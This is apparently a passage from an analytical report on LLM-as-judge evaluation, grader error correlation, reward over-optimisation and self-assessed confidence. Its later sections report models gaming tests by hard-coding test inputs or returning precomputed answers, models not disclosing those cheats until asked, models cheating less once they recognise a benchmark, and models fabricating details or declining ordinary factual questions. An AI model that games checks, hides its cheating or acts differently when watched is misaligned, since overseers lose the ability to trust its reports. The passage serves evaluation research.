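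A grader's error rates can't be determined from its scores alone. If 41 of 100 outputs pass, the grader might have made no errors, or only 30 outputs might comply, with the grader passing 90% of those and 20% of the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw pass rate is generally biased unless it is corrected for these error rates, which it estimates on a calibration set that humans have also labelled. If the rates are 90% and 20%, the corrected share is 30%: (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3.

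This works only if the labels are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that when labels contain errors, the measured rates describe agreement with the annotator, not correctness. Suppose 20 of 100 faulty merge functions fail only on ties. The grader passes exactly those 20, and the annotator, who also forgot about ties, labels them compliant. The grader passes none of the 80 functions that the annotator labels faulty, so its measured rate of false passes is 0%, while the true rate is 20%. A formula can correct for the annotator's errors if their rates are known and if they are independent of the grader's errors, both among outputs that comply and among those that don't. It would not help here, because the annotator and the grader are wrong about the same functions.

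The labelled outputs also have to resemble the ones the grader will score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point about training, where a reward model scores only the outputs of the model being trained, so its accuracy on a benchmark's outputs may be misleading. Training also changes that model's outputs, so a likelihood ratio measured at the start may not hold later.

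### How accurate are current graders?

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, contains 1,865 requests in six areas, including mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. In five of the six, each request comes with one right output and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the right one the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% over the six areas but only 66.3% on precise instructions, the area closest to compliance with a stated specification. These requests include requirements such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short program can check. General-purpose models can also do the reward model's job. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a September 2026 check in which GPT-6 chose correctly on 75% of 100 prompts from the benchmark. With a sample that small,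 its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 83%.

Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and how well the reward model picked the best of 16 outputs on other tasks. The benchmark score was a much poorer guide to how good a model would become after training on the reward model's scores. Because picking the best of four outputs only requires ranking them, a reward model could get every benchmark question right and still give no indication of whether a single output, on its own, complies with a specification.

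*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests how well judges can tell whether an output meets each requirement in an instruction. It contains 842 instructions, each broken into a checklist of about five requirements. People or checking programs established which requirements each of about 6,000 outputs met, and the outputs met 74.6% of the requirements overall. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, had an F1 score of 0.909 on met requirements and 0.681 on violated ones, while people scored 0.923 and 0.744. For violated requirements, F1 combines the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that are correct with the share of actual violations it finds, and the score for met requirements works the same way.

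The 0.909 is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that approved everything would get about 0.85. Treating the two F1 scores as coming from a single pool of requirements implies that Gemini-3-Pro approved about 95% of the requirements that were met and 40% of those that were violated, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3. This conversion is rough because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 over examples, but it suggests that the model's main weakness is missing violations, as they also conclude.

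They also asked graders to rank whole outputs without the checklist, and measured agreement with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 scored 0.133, and no dedicated reward model did better. A reward model can evidently lead a benchmark yet agree only weakly with human rankings on other requests, so it makes sense to measure its error rates on the requests at hand.

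### Graders that read the requirements

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an output, and a language model that uses one can at least identify which criterion failed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared such judges with human labels in September and October 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were right about 70% to 80% of the time on yes-or-no criteria for students' chemistry answers and chatbots' replies to health questions. If a judge is equally accurate on met and unmet criteria, 70% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and 80% gives 4. The grader in the worked example has a slightly higher ratio of 4.5.

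Each of those verdicts covers one criterion, but an output complies only if it meets all of them. If a merge function passes on each of its four clauses, each pass means a 95% chance that the clause holds, and the clauses fail independently, then the chance that all four hold is about 81%.

Long specifications in ordinary language pose another difficulty because competent judges interpret them differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, and had them judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 67.5% to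 76.8% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among all three, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the response compliant because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude rated it non-compliant because leaving out established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. In another case, a model described a simplified algorithm for approving loans. Claude accepted the response as an educational example, but o3 flagged the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules rather than oversights.

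Claude and o3 disagreed on about 32% of responses. If every response either complies or doesn't, one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so at least one of the two must be wrong on at least 16% of all responses. Alternatively, some responses may be borderline, and reading them more carefully wouldn't settle whether they comply. The requests were deliberately hard, each forcing a trade-off between two values, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

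Language models now also write the rubrics. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 169 tasks that cannot be fulfilled honestly, because each question asks for a firm conclusion that the supplied documents do not support. They also wrote a certificate for each task, listing the claims that the documents allow and forbid. One model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate. Another reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible. A judge scores that answer and an honest one by the rubric, and a verifier checks the second model's answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if that answer violates the certificate and scores at least as well as the honest one.

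One task required the probability, to one decimal place, that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials of whether it prevents infection, but the rubric, which Claude Sonnet wrote, gave full marks on that point for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials means no probability. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents gave no such figure scored 36.

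The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric was wrong, so even a perfect judge would have rewarded the wrong answer. When no output can satisfy a request, the prior probability of compliance is 0, and no likelihood ratio can raise it.

Across 150 of the tasks, the rate at which answers exploited the models' rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini, among eleven models. On 45 especially hard tasks, the lowest rate was 36%, while rubrics faithful to the certificates were never exploited. When Qin and colleagues told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rates were still 22%, 36% and 49%. These figures depend heavily on the verifier, the model that checks the certificates. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 was the verifier, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The comparison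 with the certificate-based rubrics shows that generated rubrics fail, but anyone quoting the exact rate should name the verifier.

### Evaluators who see only part of the effects

Clause 4 of the merge specification requires the function to leave its two input lists unchanged. An evaluator who looks only at the merged list cannot tell whether the function met this requirement. More generally, people score an output according to what they believe it to be, so a reward model trained on their scores learns to score outputs by how they appear to people.

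Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People who judged it by video sometimes approved when the hand was merely between the ball and the camera. In their model, what an AI system does has certain features, each with a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> for how much the evaluator cares about it:

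true value = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × (how far feature *i* is present)

evaluator's score = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> × (how far the evaluator *believes* feature *i* is present)

Suppose a correct merged list is worth 6 points and unchanged inputs are worth 4. The evaluator sees a correct list and takes it as a sign that the whole function is sound. She gives 10 points to a function that merges correctly but overwrites the inputs, though it should get 6. She would also give 10 to a compliant function, so her score has a likelihood ratio of 1 for clause 4.

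Lang and Forré propose modeling what the evaluator believes happened and treating her score as a rating of that. If she approved because she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval shows that she values grasping, and training can reward actual grasping. But this recovers her values only if her beliefs vary enough. If she takes every wrong list as a sign that the function is broken throughout, her scores are always 10 or 0. Those scores fit weights of 6 for a correct list and 4 for unchanged inputs, but they also fit 9 and 1. Once she inspects the inputs after a run, finds them changed and gives that function 6, only the first pair of weights fits. In general, the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features she believes are present vary enough to span all those that can really occur.

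This also applies to compliance, except that when *S* is explicit, nobody needs to infer the weights, because every clause must hold. But the evaluator still judges the function she thinks she has seen. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they concede that exact models of people's beliefs are unrealistic. They suggest using large AI models to build approximate ones, but have not yet tried this.

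Automated graders can also see only part of the work they grade. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, by default gives each judge only the last five states of the agent's run, plus text about the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent deleted a file early on and nothing in that material reveals it, the judge can't take the deletion into account.

### When a second grader helps

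Adding a second grader can help when the first is unreliable, but how much it helps depends on whether their errors are independent. With the same 30% chance of compliance and likelihood ratio of 4.5 as before, a pass from the first grader raises the probability of compliance to about 66%. Suppose a second grader with the same error rates also passes the output. Their errors are independent if, once we know whether the output complies, knowing the first verdict doesn't help us predict the second. In that case the ratios multiply, so the odds become 3/7 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 8.7, and the probability rises to about 90%. If the second grader is instead a copy that always gives the same verdict, it was certain to pass the output once the first did, whether or not the output complies. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at about 66%.

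Real pairs of graders fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the rates at which two graders accept false claims, and let ρ be the correlation between those errors. The probability that both accept a false claim is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

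If two graders each wrongly pass 20% of non-compliant outputs, both will pass 4% of them if their errors are independent and 20% if their errors always coincide. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the yes-or-no answers of 15 open-weight models. At that correlation, both graders would pass 8% of non-compliant outputs. If their verdicts on compliant outputs are correlated to the same degree, two passes raise the probability that an output complies from 30% to about 82%, compared with 90% if the graders are independent.

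Agreement between two models was often misleading in their tests. On three of the five datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in the median pair accepted were false. The models answered without reasoning first, so graders that reason at length may do better. Pairing models from different families helped little. With one kind of classifier, which uses a model's internal activity instead of its answer, the correlation was 0.26 for different-family pairs and 0.36 for same-family pairs. But different-family pairs accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9% of the time against 9.8%, because individual error rates matter as much as correlation.

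Some shared errors can be detected without trusted labels. If two graders both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they are both wrong about one of the claims. On the same three datasets, such contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims both graders accepted were false. But this check misses the error when both graders accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent.

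Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts *k* judges with average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

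*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

As one adds similar judges, the number of independent votes they are worth approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6. The nine-judge panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, at 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found by a similar measure that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes.

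As models improve, a judge may share more errors with the model it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. As a result, a model acting as judge tended to overrate weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it would have given the same one. This problem is especially likely when a model judges its own output.

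Rao and Callison-Burch found something similar in systems with very different designs. Jev, a commercial classifier, returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without an explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language-model judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

Some of this apparent agreement in error could come from bad labels, because every good judge will "err" in the same way when the human label is wrong. This is a concern for contested questions such as Kohli's, but bad labels cannot explain all of the agreement. Gorbett and colleagues also used simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors, and the correlation there was 0.28, slightly above their average.

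A second grader is therefore most useful when its errors have different causes from the first grader's, even if it makes more of them. Suppose it passes 80% of compliant outputs and 30% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.7, but its errors are independent of the first grader's. Two passes then raise the probability of compliance from 30% to about 84%, slightly more than the 82% from two better graders with a correlation of 0.25. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in panels of five and seven judges. Replacing at most two members that ranked among the six most accurate models with models that ranked fifteenth or lower made the panels up to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

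## What happens to the evidence when a system is trained on the score?

In the earlier case, 30 of 100 outputs comply, and the grader passes 27 of those and 14 of the other 70. Suppose developers train the system on these verdicts until every output passes, while the proportion of compliant outputs among those that pass stays the same. Compliance rises from 30% to 27 in 41, or about 66%, but a pass is no longer evidence of compliance, because every output now passes whether or not it complies. A user who knew the 66% figure and still applied the old likelihood ratio of 4.5 would count the same evidence twice and get about 90%.

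Even this case is optimistic. Training favours whatever passes, so if non-compliant passes are easier to produce than compliant ones, their share will grow.

### Picking the best of many

Selection can do the same damage without any training. In best-of-*n* selection, the system produces *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one sample in 1,000 has a defect that always gets the top score. A defective output then wins whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>:

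| Samples | Chance that the winner is defective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The grader is equally accurate in the first and last rows. About nine times in ten, someone who checked it on 100 random outputs would never see the defect. They could then truthfully report that the grader had never given a defective output the top score, but that record would be a very poor guide to whether the highest-scoring output of 1,000 is defective.

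Reinforcement learning shifts probability more gradually. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs: a good one, a mediocre one and a rare "hack". Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the untrained model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the hack and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ means harder optimisation:

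| | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

On the untrained model's outputs, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.82, so the reward looks like a good proxy. Gentle optimisation mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. After that, the model can gain little more reward except by producing the hack, so acceptability falls while the reward keeps rising.

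### The measurement by Gao and colleagues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models as proxies on 100,000 pairs of outputs labelled by the gold model. Then they optimised against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

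They measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the initial model's. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 for 100 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward *R* followed two curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

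Here α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second falls more slowly after its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using batches of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

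Random error alone would not produce the fall. In the earlier example of a reward equal to θ plus noise, expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

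Their gold reward was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### Later models and reward models

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement and immediate decline among the possible outcomes of optimizing an imperfect proxy, besides a rise and fall. Results from later best-of-*n* tests also vary. *APLOT* (2025) used reward models to select among outputs from Qwen 2.5 models. Several existing reward models stopped helping or did harm beyond a divergence of 2, which is roughly equivalent to choosing the best of 19 outputs, while the paper's new method kept improving results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*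 (2026) compared three reward models on batches of up to 405 outputs. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored its chosen outputs higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model gave the Bradley-Terry choices the lowest scores.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent measurement in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale, and measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, that share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing. The gold reward levelled off but did not collapse, which they attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the initial model. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat.

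*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, so a plateau in true reward doesn't count. But a plateau still weakens the score as evidence, because after step 370 a rising score was no sign that the outputs were getting better.

The models learned different behaviour depending on the proxy. Wang and colleagues asked them about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, where the honest answer is that the model cannot verify the item. Neither proxy could check facts, but the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Models trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to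 look the answer up.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that training on human preferences produces confident fabrication because raters penalise "I don't know". The Qwen result fits this argument. The Llama result doesn't, but it doesn't refute the argument either, because the proxies learned from another reward model's preferences rather than people's. Together, the results suggest that a model learns whatever its particular grader overrates, which may not be confidence.

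### Passing the tests and missing the task

Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. With test suites, this often means writing code that recognises the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that this kind of cheating increased in every model after fine-tuning. In one, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it accounted for 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. That count excludes solutions that merely passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones, since these may just contain an ordinary bug, as the `<` function does.

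Some models can sometimes tell that they haven't done the task as intended. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring system had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its shortcuts were in line with what users wanted.

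In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification or each other, so any pass is a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120, always by adding a special case for the failing test. The models cheated 55 times across all conditions and disclosed every cheat when Ghosh asked for a final report. One wrote that the tests passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". Sonnet and Opus, which were responsible for 52 of the cheats, never mentioned the special case before Ghosh asked.

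Models are not always this forthcoming. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1% over 475 runs per model on cybersecurity tasks, with the models calling their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Differences in tasks, models or questions could each explain the contrast with Ghosh's result.

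When o3 answers "no", it evidently has enough information to judge its code correctly, at least once somebody asks. It may not have made that judgment while writing the code, since the question itself may have prompted it. The judgment also may not affect what the model submits. If the training reward depended only on the score, a model that submitted code it considered a failure would have received the same reward as a model that submitted the same code and thought it complied. Users therefore can't assume that a model would call its code compliant just because it submitted it.

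Instructions can sometimes reduce cheating. On 60 of the impossible tasks, adding a sentence telling Sonnet not to special-case tests cut its cheats from 22 to 1, according to Ghosh. Similar instructions made almost no difference to o3 in METR's test. Their effect may also fade if training keeps rewarding the shortcut. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning but did not prevent it. One model identified the tricks as hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

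### A theoretical limit on fixed proxies

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result about much more capable systems. A designer has a true reward *r*\* over outcomes and gives the agent a fixed proxy *r̂*. The agent knows how its environment works and does whatever maximises expected proxy reward.

They compare two ignorant baselines. *V*<sub>0</sub> is the best average true reward from behaviour chosen without any information about the environment or *r*\*. A robot with random controls, for instance, falls over and does little harm. *V̄* is the best average true reward when a fully capable agent optimises a reward function unrelated to *r*\*. In the situations they have in mind this is far worse, because such an agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call an outcome catastrophic if the average true reward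 falls below a threshold *V*<sup>†</sup> between the two baselines. To stay above it, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

*I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*<sup>†</sup> ‖ *V̄* + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline, and *D*(*a* ‖ *b*) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *a* and *b*. The quantity *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. Roughly, the designer has to list safe outcomes in advance without knowing which will be attainable, so the list needs about 1/*p* entries.

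The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes, that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent of one another.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the values used. With *V*<sup>†</sup> = 0.5, *V̄* + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and *p* = one in a billion, it is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a dataset could easily hold. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, but they count the bits needed to write out an entire outcome. The bound requires only enough bits to pick out a safe outcome, which could be far fewer.

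The independence assumption is an even bigger problem for applying the theorem to compliance. Under it, learning about one outcome gives no information about any other, which the three acknowledge as a limitation. They extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but still assume independence between groups. A precise specification generalises much further than that. The four clauses of *S* fit in a short paragraph and determine, for every possible merge function, whether it complies. The theorem is therefore more worrying for proxies for everything a designer cares about than for a grader that checks *S*.

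They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to some level, beats *V*<sub>0</sub>, provided that some of the best uninformed choices are sometimes truly better than others. The proof doesn't identify that level.

### Repairing the evidence

Limiting optimisation keeps the outputs close to the ones on which somebody measured the grader. Best-of-*n* selection can make a given kind of output at most *n* times as probable as it was. If 0.1% of ordinary outputs have a defect that the grader rewards, at most 1% of the outputs selected from batches of ten will have it. However, limiting optimisation also means missing any better outputs that a larger search would have found. The developer also has to decide when to stop, and can't use the proxy's score to do so because it keeps rising after the outputs'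 actual quality has peaked. A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve this problem. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although they caution that the result may depend on their settings.

Fresh labels allow a more direct repair, because people can measure the grader's errors again on the outputs that the trained system now produces, and retrain the grader on them. Suppose developers split training over a distance *d* into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

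*k* × (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β log *d*) + β*d* log *k*

so relabelling adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further gain costs twice as many rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. It also matters which outputs get the labels. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best responses, so labels on typical outputs may do little good.

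Wang and colleagues tested a variant in which random audits during training replaced the proxy's score with the gold reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated the output. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the initial model's 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with audits of 2% of outputs and large penalties, and 71.4% with audits of 20% and small penalties. The 20% schedule needs about 61,000 gold labels over the 600 steps. That is practical when a reward model supplies them but expensive with people, who may also have forgotten about ties. Auditing outputs on which two proxies disagreed raised the figure to 73.1% with about 25,000 labels. Two cheaper remedies did worse than training without audits. A penalty on length gave 60.4%, and using the lower of two proxies' scores gave 61.4%. The second result is less surprising because neither proxy could check facts.

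A held-out grader is one whose scores never influence training or selection. Nothing has selected for its particular errors, so its old error rates remain a reasonable guide, except where it shares errors with the grader used in training. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 samples has the defect 63% of the time. Assuming it complies otherwise, a pass from a held-out grader that passes 90% of compliant outputs and 20% of defective ones raises the probability of compliance from 37% to about 72%. To get this benefit, the developer has to leave a useful grader out of training. The developer can also easily lose the benefit by going through candidates until one satisfies the held-out grader, because that makes the grader part of the selection.

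METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A falling rate of detected cheating could then mean that the model is cheating less or that it is hiding its cheating better. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fixing those instead.

This makes the latest figures hard to interpret. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The low figure is good news if the model behaves the same way outside tests. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut 34% of the time, and only 7% after the prompt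 mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the results hold up, developers will have to keep the model from recognising the test as well as keep the grader out of training.

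## What can a model tell about its own outputs?

Most of the graders discussed so far judged outputs from the outside. The model that wrote a merge function may have information these graders lack, such as how close it came to writing `<` instead of `<=`.

Developers have four main ways to learn what a model can tell about its own outputs. They can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, or have it check the answer for mistakes. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside the network rather than on what the model writes. Finally, they can ask the model to report after the task whether it followed its instructions.

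### Asking for a probability

A developer can show a language model a merge function, ask whether the function meets the specification, and read the probability the model assigns to "yes". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used a version of this method, asking models whether their own answers to questions were true. With a suitable format, the larger models were fairly well calibrated, which means, for example, that roughly 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be true were true.

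The model can also write its confidence as a number, which works even when people outside the company can't see its probabilities. These numbers are less trustworthy than the probabilities. According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), models trained to follow instructions often give high scores to wrong answers.

Even good calibration may not help much. If 70% of merge functions comply, a model that reports 70% for every function is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the same number to the `<=` and `<` versions, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1.

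Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores the same as one given with 10%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained this way are systematically overconfident, and concludes that developers have to train for calibration separately.

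One way to do so is with the Brier score, which *RL-ARC* (2026) uses. Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The penalty is (*c* − *y*)². If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

which is lowest when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the actual probability. On its own, though, this penalty has a loophole. A model could avoid it completely by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. If a correct answer also earns 1, the expected reward at *c* = *p* is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², and the model has to be accurate as well as honest to do well.

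The results of calibration training are mixed. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the model gave low confidence to most of the errors it still made after training. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence stays concentrated on a few values throughout training. If a model nearly always writes 95%, training has few chances to reward it for writing 40%. The paper's remedy is to train the model before this stage on examples that include wrong answers with low confidence, without training it to imitate the wrong solutions.

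*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found the same bunching on coding problems, where correct and incorrect answers shared the same few confidence values. It replaces the written number with the relative probability of two reserved symbols, which training can adjust smoothly. This method had the best accuracy and calibration of those the paper compared.

All of these methods depend on where *y* comes from. If it comes from the ten test merges without ties, the model learns to predict whether a function will pass those tests. It could then give the `<` function a 99% probability and be perfectly calibrated against those tests.

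### Guessing when it would be better to decline

A model could also have a good idea of its chances of being right and answer anyway. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how well models recognise gaps in their knowledge. The test originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and models could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that at launch all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

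The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions the model gets right, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it doesn't produce the correct answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate in the current results is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

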